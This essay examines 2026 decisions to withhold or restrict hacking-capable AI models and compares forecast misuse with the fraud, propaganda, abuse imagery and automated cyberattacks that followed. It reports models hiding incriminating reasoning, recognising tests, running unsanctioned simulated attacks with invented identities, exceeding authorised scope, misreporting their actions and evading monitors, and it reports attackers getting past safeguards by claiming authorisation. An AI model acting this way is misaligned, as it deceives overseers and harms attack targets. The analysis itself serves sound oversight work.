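Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) bases the case for this on what the model did in a few weeks of testing, and does not mention a threshold. In those weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

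Anthropic described three of the discoveries:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
- several flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine

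The programs' maintainers had already fixed all three flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Once a fix is out, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April.

This was much better evidence than the forecast and fake product reviews OpenAI had for GPT-2, because a maintainer can confirm that a flaw is real. Outsiders could not check the total of "thousands" in April, but the model's test scores were consistent with it. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

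Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* from DeepLearning.AI.

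Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class widely, though not necessarily Mythos Preview itself, once it could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. In June it opened Fable 5 to the public with filters on hacking requests, and limited Mythos 5 to approved users. In October it replaced the Glasswing list with three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the level that suited their work.

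So within about two months the public had a comparable model, but without the capabilities that had worried Anthropic most. The filters are necessarily crude. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software. Other techniques, such as writing an exploit, are routine in both legitimate security tests and crimes. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission, which a filter often cannot determine from the text of a request alone.

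### What the June withdrawal left behind

On 12 June, days after Fable 5 became available, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. Both models stayed off until 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could have stopped new downloads from the company's site, but copies abroad would have kept working.

The shutdown ended access within hours, but it could not reverse what people had already done with the models. Anyone who had used a model to find a software flaw still knew about the flaw, and any attack code they had saved would run without the model. The only remedy is to repair the software. Competitors also kept any answers they had collected for distillation.

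Defenders lost access to the models when everyone else did. A security team halfway through checking its software with Mythos 5 had to stop or switch to a weaker model, leaving any undiscovered flaws in place. A developer that can tell which users an order covers can avoid this by cutting off only those users, but Anthropic could not.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened protection of the weights, and began to monitor the model's written reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

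OpenAI took these steps before anyone outside the company had used Astra, because a model can do damage before it is released. Another unreleased model had done so in the July intrusion into Hugging Face. After that incident, OpenAI had also paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

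On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

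Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

A working attack on real software is about the strongest evidence of ability there is, since a model cannot produce one by luck or by memorising a test. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the examples in the post cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all its evidence together, and if it went slightly beyond what it had proved, it erred on the side of caution.

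### The safeguards for release

OpenAI wanted protection against two dangers: criminals using Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

To keep criminals from misusing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more reliably. In tests of tricks for getting around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting an answer. OpenAI therefore added separate filters, stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and monitoring across several conversations.

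To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a working exploit. Even if a model cheated in none of 100 tests, its true rate of cheating could be as high as about 3%. It may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's documentation describes Astra as unusually aware of being evaluated and able to alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

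OpenAI's score of zero was evidently specific to its own test. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the released Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, in which the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

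In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and all paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities and planned to add more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

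### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the launch. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it was too good at hacking, although its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been the first model at the Critical threshold. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to go beyond its instructions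 without checking back, and to mislead people about its actions.

OpenAI thus released one model at the Critical level and held back the next because of its behaviour. A capability threshold alone would not have distinguished the two models. Capability and behaviour are still connected, because a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous if it can also break into well-protected computers.

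OpenAI also could not simply train the model to be as cautious as possible. Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that always gets past obstacles will sometimes bypass restrictions that people set deliberately.

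Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model while it worked on the faults. It also kept releasing other models. According to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol came out at OpenAI's developer conference the day after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. It came with a safety report, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which included tests of deception and of respect for warnings. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

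Both November models met the Critical threshold for hacking. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found they behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The new Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company's standard cannot have been that a new model must match the old one on every measure. The fault may have been milder this time, but outsiders cannot easily tell where "the bar" is.

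### How far behind the open models were

Holding back a hosted model gains time only until people can get an equivalent elsewhere. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

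AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that require ten years' experience in security. It then looked for the earlier closed model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

The longer figure came from simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, in a simulation that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considered the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer of them, and because a model might stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from lacking a hacking skill.

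CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Other comparisons suggested a smaller gap. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reported in April that Z.AI's earlier GLM 5.1 had beaten Opus 4.6 at rediscovering a set of unpublished flaws. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. These results do not contradict AISI's, because a model can match another at finding flaws without being able to combine them into an attack.

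AISI also made little effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably overestimated the lag slightly. It warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a CyberGym score of 84.5%, slightly above the 83.1% for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. It delayed releasing the weights for safety work, then published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By CyberGym score, anyone could download the equivalent of Mythos Preview 140 days after Anthropic announced it.

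That result comes from a single benchmark, CyberGym, which does not cover a whole attack, and it was reported by a company that had trained for such tasks. GLM-5.3 could still have been well behind Mythos Preview in the capabilities that worried Anthropic, and the head start would then have lasted longer. It could also have been shorter over some attackers, who might have stolen access to a hosted model or got around its filters.

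### What the time was worth

The delays of 2026 differed in length and in purpose.

| Model | Start of the delay | Wider access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, selected defenders only | June, through the filtered Fable 5 | About 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August, public warning | From 3 September, hosted | 27 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, security partners only | 25 August, open weights | 11 days |
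| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September, launch cancelled | 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra instead | 50 days |

OpenAI spent its 27 days mostly on safeguards for Astra, which kept working after the launch because the company still ran the model. Z.AI also used its delay to strengthen safeguards, but users could remove many of them once they had the weights. Z.AI had promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, but it could not enforce that on downloaded copies. The lasting benefit of delaying GLM-5.3 was therefore whatever Z.AI's security partners managed to repair in eleven days. The precedent may be more valuable than the repairs, since one observer quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

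Glasswing was designed mainly to get software repaired. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainer writes and releases a repair and users install it. Suppose defenders know about every flaw on the first day, and the share of machines repaired after *t* months is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time a repair takes. The table uses invented values of *τ* for three kinds of equipment.

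| Average time to repair | After 11 days | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (browsers that update themselves) | 30% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 6 months (company servers) | 6% | 49% | 69% |
| 24 months (industrial controllers) | 1.5% | 15% | 25% |

A four-month head start is nearly enough for browsers but does little for industrial equipment. An industry commentator in SecureWorld expected cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most harm to this equipment, along with security cameras and building controls, because owners often do not know what devices they have and seldom update them. Even AISI's old estimate of ten months would have been too short for these machines.

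The table's figures are also favorable to defenders. If defenders find only 80% of the flaws that attackers will later find, the 49% for company servers falls to 39%. Each repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program and then attack machines that have not been updated. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures a closely related skill.

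A count of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer people became. Anthropic promised in April to report within 90 days on what its partners had fixed. That number is more useful, but readers would also need to know how many machines had received the fixes. The company thought that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

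A short head start is still useful. Some programs run on billions of devices that update themselves, and fixing a serious flaw in one of these programs before criminals find it is a large benefit. A developer can also make the same delay more useful by choosing partners who can repair widely used software and by paying for maintainers' time, as Anthropic did with its donations.

### Publicity, profit and unequal access

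Critics had accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to generate publicity, and the restrictions of 2026 drew the same suspicion, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling investors how powerful it is. Jackson expected the same charge about GPT-6.1 Astra but thought the facts were against it. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, OpenAI lost its main new product on the eve of its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. For Mythos Preview, the better answer is that the danger was real, even if the publicity may have been welcome, since maintainers had repaired real flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux.

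Commercial advantage is harder to dismiss as a motive for the limited release. Anthropic's free credits introduced its model to some of the world's richest companies, which would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Having few customers also makes distillation harder. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have sold the model more widely.

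Restricting a model to selected defenders also excludes most of the people who need defending. A hospital or a small software company would not be among the 50 or so organisations in Glasswing. Such an organisation benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a program it uses, but no Glasswing member was likely to examine software that only it runs. The Pentagon also went without Mythos, having reaffirmed its own ban on the model in September, according to Semafor.

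Those outside the list had to use filtered models, and the filters can block honest users by mistake. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that a ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action, whereas a task sent through the API would stop. Anthropic's access levels and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue try to let more defenders past the filters, but every additional member raises the chance that an attacker gets in too.

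Jackson mainly objected to OpenAI making the decision itself. He approved of its choice on GPT-6.1 Astra but thought it reckless to depend on such choices, because the company had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and its competitors had every reason to exploit a rival's delay. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

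## The misuse that followed, compared with the predictions

A developer that publishes a model because it expects little misuse, or withholds one because it expects a lot, is making a prediction. We can now compare many of these predictions with what people did. A fair comparison needs rules, because a forecast as vague as "someone will misuse this" is bound to come true, and a crime that involved a model might have happened without it.

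### Rules for scoring a prediction

A prediction needs to specify a date, a harm, a kind of actor and a scale. Nobody can show that a prediction was wrong if it has no date, and a single prank is enough to confirm it if it has no scale. The kind of actor matters because a precaution that stops amateurs may not slow an intelligence agency.

An outcome can be attributed to a particular release only if there is evidence that someone used the released model, or one derived from it, and if that person's alternatives would have worked less well. If the alternatives were just as good, the release added little, even if the model appears often in police files.

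OpenAI forecast in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to automate spam and phishing. Like most such forecasts, it left much unspecified. The right-hand column of the table fills these gaps with invented details.

| Element | OpenAI's forecast | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Date | None | By the end of 2021 |
| Harm | Spam and phishing | Machine-written messages that reach real targets |
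| Actor | Malicious users in general | Criminals who can program moderately well |
| Scale | None | At least one campaign of 100,000 messages |

No known campaign matches the predicted misuse of GPT-2. When OpenAI searched forums in 2019, it found people discussing the idea but nobody writing the code. The best-known misuse outside a laboratory was a demonstration by Max Weiss, a Harvard student. In October 2019 he used a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments the government's website received. He then told officials, who removed them. Spammers also had templates and cheap writers, so GPT-2 would have had to be much better to be worth the trouble. Judging the predictions by a date chosen in hindsight is a little unfair to OpenAI, but a later date would not help, because much better models soon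 replaced GPT-2.

The same forecast looks accurate if it is applied to language models in general. Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda ran detectors over malicious emails sent between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails impersonating a colleague or supplier to obtain money. The AkiraBot campaign, which used GPT-4o mini, successfully spammed at least 80,000 websites, close to the scale in the table. But its files date from September 2024, more than five years after OpenAI's warning. The prediction was therefore right about language models but wrong about GPT-2, and only the error about GPT-2 bears on whether OpenAI should have withheld that model's weights.

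The email study measured its detectors' error rate by assuming that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it could not have found any earlier spam from GPT-2. It also could not identify which model had written a later message, so it does not show how much of the 51% came from open-weight models rather than hosted ones.

### Fraud

More machine-written spam does not necessarily mean more victims. In an experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024), 54% of recipients clicked a link in phishing emails that hosted models had researched and written automatically. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic phishing emails. The experiment had only 101 participants, but it suggests that a model can give every fraudster emails nearly as effective as an expert's for very little money.

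Official figures do not show this effect clearly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 299,000 complaints of phishing in 2023 and 193,000 in 2024, while reported losses from all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Better phishing could explain both changes, since people don't report phishing they don't recognise, but so could a shift towards investment fraud or a change in who files complaints. Victims also have no way of knowing which model wrote a message, so the figures don't record it.

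Developers' threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements sent the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed them to staff, who used ChatGPT to write romantic messages and then pressed the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this estimate on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, including daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, but could not verify their figures.

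This case partly supports Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued after the LLaMA leak that writing was not what limited criminals. OpenAI also concluded that a scam's success depended heavily on how it reached its targets, however it used AI. But a romance scam takes weeks of conversation with each victim, often in a language the scammer does not speak. A model saves far more labour in those conversations than in writing the opening message, and Narayanan and Kapoor overlooked that work in their argument about spam.

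In its October 2025 report, OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. The estimate does not measure the money lost or saved. One completed fraud can cost a victim $12,000, while many people who ask about a suspicious message would have ignored it anyway.

All of this concerns hosted models, and most of what is known about AI-assisted fraud comes from the companies that host them. Nobody has confirmed a large-scale case of the "loads of personalized spam" that leaked weights were forecast to bring, but no good test has ruled it out either.

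### Influence operations

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported and disrupted more than 40 networks in 20 months, including hackers and fraudsters as well as propagandists. People did use language models for propaganda, as OpenAI had feared in 2019. But the forecast also implied that easily produced text would change what large numbers of people read, and that part has held up badly.

The 2026 report compares posts that one operation produced in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. All the text came from the same model, so OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the accounts already were. Independent work also suggests that AI played a limited role, which is useful because OpenAI has a reason to play down its own product's importance. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes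 in the UK's 2024 general election. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world that year. Half had no deceptive purpose, and they judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, so those cases fail the rule about alternatives.

A study in *PNAS Nexus* by Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) is the best evidence on the other side. They followed a propaganda website with Russian ties before and after it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles as persuasive as before. AI helped the propagandist by making the articles easier to produce without making them less persuasive, but these results don't show how many people changed their minds.

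The 2026 report also includes a rare description of operations that used open weights. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports. According to OpenAI, these described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines, "especially Chinese ones". OpenAI's researchers then found online activity that matched some of the tactics. The campaign against Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT had refused to help plan, seems to have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI would probably have learned nothing about it if the user hadn't wanted help with editing. The operators had hundreds of employees to write posts, though, so they might have managed nearly as well without any model.

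### Sexual images and Stable Diffusion

In the clearest case of harm from published weights, people used Stable Diffusion to make child abuse images, a danger that the early debate about fake news largely missed. The model's licence prohibited exploiting minors, but neither the licence nor the optional filter for explicit images prevented this use.

In autumn 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The IWF reported that offenders relied on open-source image models, which they could download legally and run offline with no chance of detection. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using one such model, Stable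 Diffusion, to make thousands of these images.

These cases fit the rule about alternatives unusually well, because DALL-E 2 and other large hosted generators blocked requests for this material. Offenders could already edit photographs by hand, but that was slow and took skill. With the weights, they could also fine-tune a model on pictures of a particular child, which a hosted service would not have allowed.

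In 2024 the IWF confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated abuse material, up from 51 in 2023. These were less than 0.1% of the more than 291,000 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2024, but the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos then rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The IWF has described offenders fine-tuning freely available video models, but it has not traced every video to a particular model.

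On sexual images of adults, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitate identifiable people. Most were fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion or Flux, a later open model. Making one took as few as 20 photographs. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, and some variants had innocent uses, but many carried tags that showed a sexual purpose.

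Attempts to withdraw these models have had limited results. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images listed in LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. He recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted the official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a detailed public explanation. The deletion broke software that downloaded the model from that address and made the model slightly harder for newcomers to find. But other users soon uploaded copies to Hugging Face, and nobody could withdraw the copies and fine-tuned versions on private machines.

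Much the same happened in 2025 when Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned variants that imitate real people. Users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported that July. Replacing a model has not worked much better than deleting it. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022, but many users kept using version 1.5.

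Hosted models can also cause this harm on a huge scale if their developers fail to block abuse. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI could still restrict the feature once governments objected, whereas Stability AI and Runway could not restrict models whose weights were already public.

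### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, the security company ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the program, PromptLock, used the smaller gpt-oss model to write new attack scripts while it ran.

OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) records that researchers at New York University wrote PromptLock to show what AI-powered ransomware might do, and that nobody had used it maliciously. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had said from the start that it had not seen it in a real attack. A group of academics then contacted the company, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025).

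PromptLock therefore shows that gpt-oss could power ransomware, but not that criminals wanted to use it that way. Anyone who judged OpenAI's decision by the first headlines would have wrongly assumed that PromptLock had a victim.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A year later, on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency blamed freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models to people who could not or would not open their own accounts.

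A framework of this kind is a program that gives a language model tools, a list of tasks and instructions to keep going. Artex, the one attracting most attention, appeared on GitHub in summer 2026 as software for testing an organisation's defences with its permission. A user describes a goal in words, and several AI agents then look for weaknesses, break in and copy data. Artex works with almost any model. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that, according to the FBI, some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

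Attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and used a compromised backup service to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 of its customers, according to the FBI alert printed in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China had used Artex, running on a DeepSeek model, to target more than 200 organisations and had deeply penetrated two Latin American foreign ministries (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026). By December the FBI was describing a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026).

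The list excludes a series of outages in November that hit Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic, because *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence linked them to Artex.

#### Which models the attackers used

The FBI examined Artex installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and cheap and did not visibly object when users called the work a security test. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, the security engineer Vehent (2026) likewise found that the attackers had used middling open-weight models and well-known techniques, without exploiting previously unknown software flaws. In South Korea, for example, the attackers found web pages that returned customers' details and tried one customer number after another on them.

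Hackers also used hosted American models. CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August and found that they mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek models. All four had got past the safeguards, often by pretending that the work was authorised (Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026)). One Artex agent that planted malicious files on Hugging Face in November ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Greig adds that Amazon found groups stealing the keys to other people's AI accounts and using those accounts to search for more keys.

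The evidence that attackers used open-weight models is thus strong, but it is much harder to show that the misuse happened because the weights were published. The FBI did not say whether attackers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines or paid for them as a hosted service. Vehent is right that closing accounts no longer works against people who run the model themselves, but DeepSeek could close the accounts of customers on its own service. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and sold the same cheap access with the same weak safeguards, much of the misuse might have happened anyway.

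Stolen and resold accounts were another alternative, but a worse one, because they take money or effort to get and the real owner or the developer can shut them off at any time. Open weights probably made the attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but I would not estimate by how much.

#### What the forecasts had missed

The NCSC said that the frameworks gave attackers "no new capability", but also that they brought "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the frameworks let attackers do more of what they could already do. An agent tries the same methods as a person, but it works faster, checks everything and costs little to run against hundreds of targets at once. The agency thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

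Developers had mostly not tested for the kind of misuse that followed. OpenAI checked whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss could solve professional-level puzzles and break into simulated networks, and its later thresholds concern attacks on well-protected systems. A model that fails all of those tests can still try a thousand websites and find a forgotten password on one of them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) came closer to predicting this misuse in July, when it reported researchers' view that cost and restricted access were ceasing to hold criminals back.

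Artex also shows that withdrawing a program can have little effect. In October its developer said that criminals had abused the program but denied responsibility for their crimes, and later removed it from GitHub. In early November researchers could still see more than 1,600 installations on the open internet, and altered copies and a paid version were still circulating.

### Vulnerability disclosures and Lambert's second thoughts

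A separate fear was that open models would find so many unknown flaws that defenders could not keep up. The number of known flaws did jump. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone repaired more than a thousand in October. Serious flaws in PHP and GitLab, which many websites and programmers use, helped give the month the name "Black October". But a disclosed flaw is often a success for defenders, and officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited the newly found flaws.

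Other kinds of attacks were increasing. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms to automated attackers in October and counted twenty more related incidents in the following three weeks. Their employer, Wiz, sells protection against such attacks, and part of the increase may reflect companies looking harder for them.

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks before that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He said that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability, and that there was little public evidence of harm more than a month after its weights came out. He expected incidents to rise faster, but no sudden disaster.

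In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it", and admitted that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected expensive and difficult changes in how companies build software, and gave more credit to people who had warned of an unstable period. He still objected to the strongest warnings, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He also held that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

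Lambert's premise that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview is open to question. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 higher in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but others can repeat tests like these on the public weights.

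If GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview, a quiet September is weaker evidence of what publishing Mythos would have done. Lambert was also imagining a release in April, before the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws. The attacks that followed do not prove him wrong, because most of the attackers whose models are known used models weaker than GLM-5.3.

### Biology

Investigators have not publicly linked any biological attack to a language model, open or hosted. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Nobody outside governments knows how many people have tried to get a model's help with a biological attack, how many gave up, or what a skilled group could do with a fine-tuned copy of a recent model.

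The lack of attacks is weak evidence because such attacks were already very rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year without AI, and that open models would triple it to 3%. The chance of three years without an attack would then be 97% if the models made no difference and 91% if they tripled the risk. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of a tripling only from 50% to about 48%. Most of the evidence will have to come from laboratory trials and tests of fine-tuned models, since waiting for outcomes would take decades or end in a catastrophe.

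### Why the record is incomplete

Known cases of misuse overrepresent hosted models, because their developers keep logs and publish what they find. Suppose criminals commit 500 frauds with hosted models and 500 with open ones, and investigators discover 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. The investigators would know of 200 hosted cases and 25 open ones, and might conclude that hosted models account for 89% of the frauds. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about Anthropic's threat reports, which cover only Anthropic's models and so probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

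Attackers' mistakes provide evidence that does not depend on a developer's logs. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had left their servers open, and many Artex users never secured the program's control panel. This evidence covers both kinds of model, but it comes from careless people. A disciplined group with a private copy of a model would not appear in this evidence or in a developer's logs.

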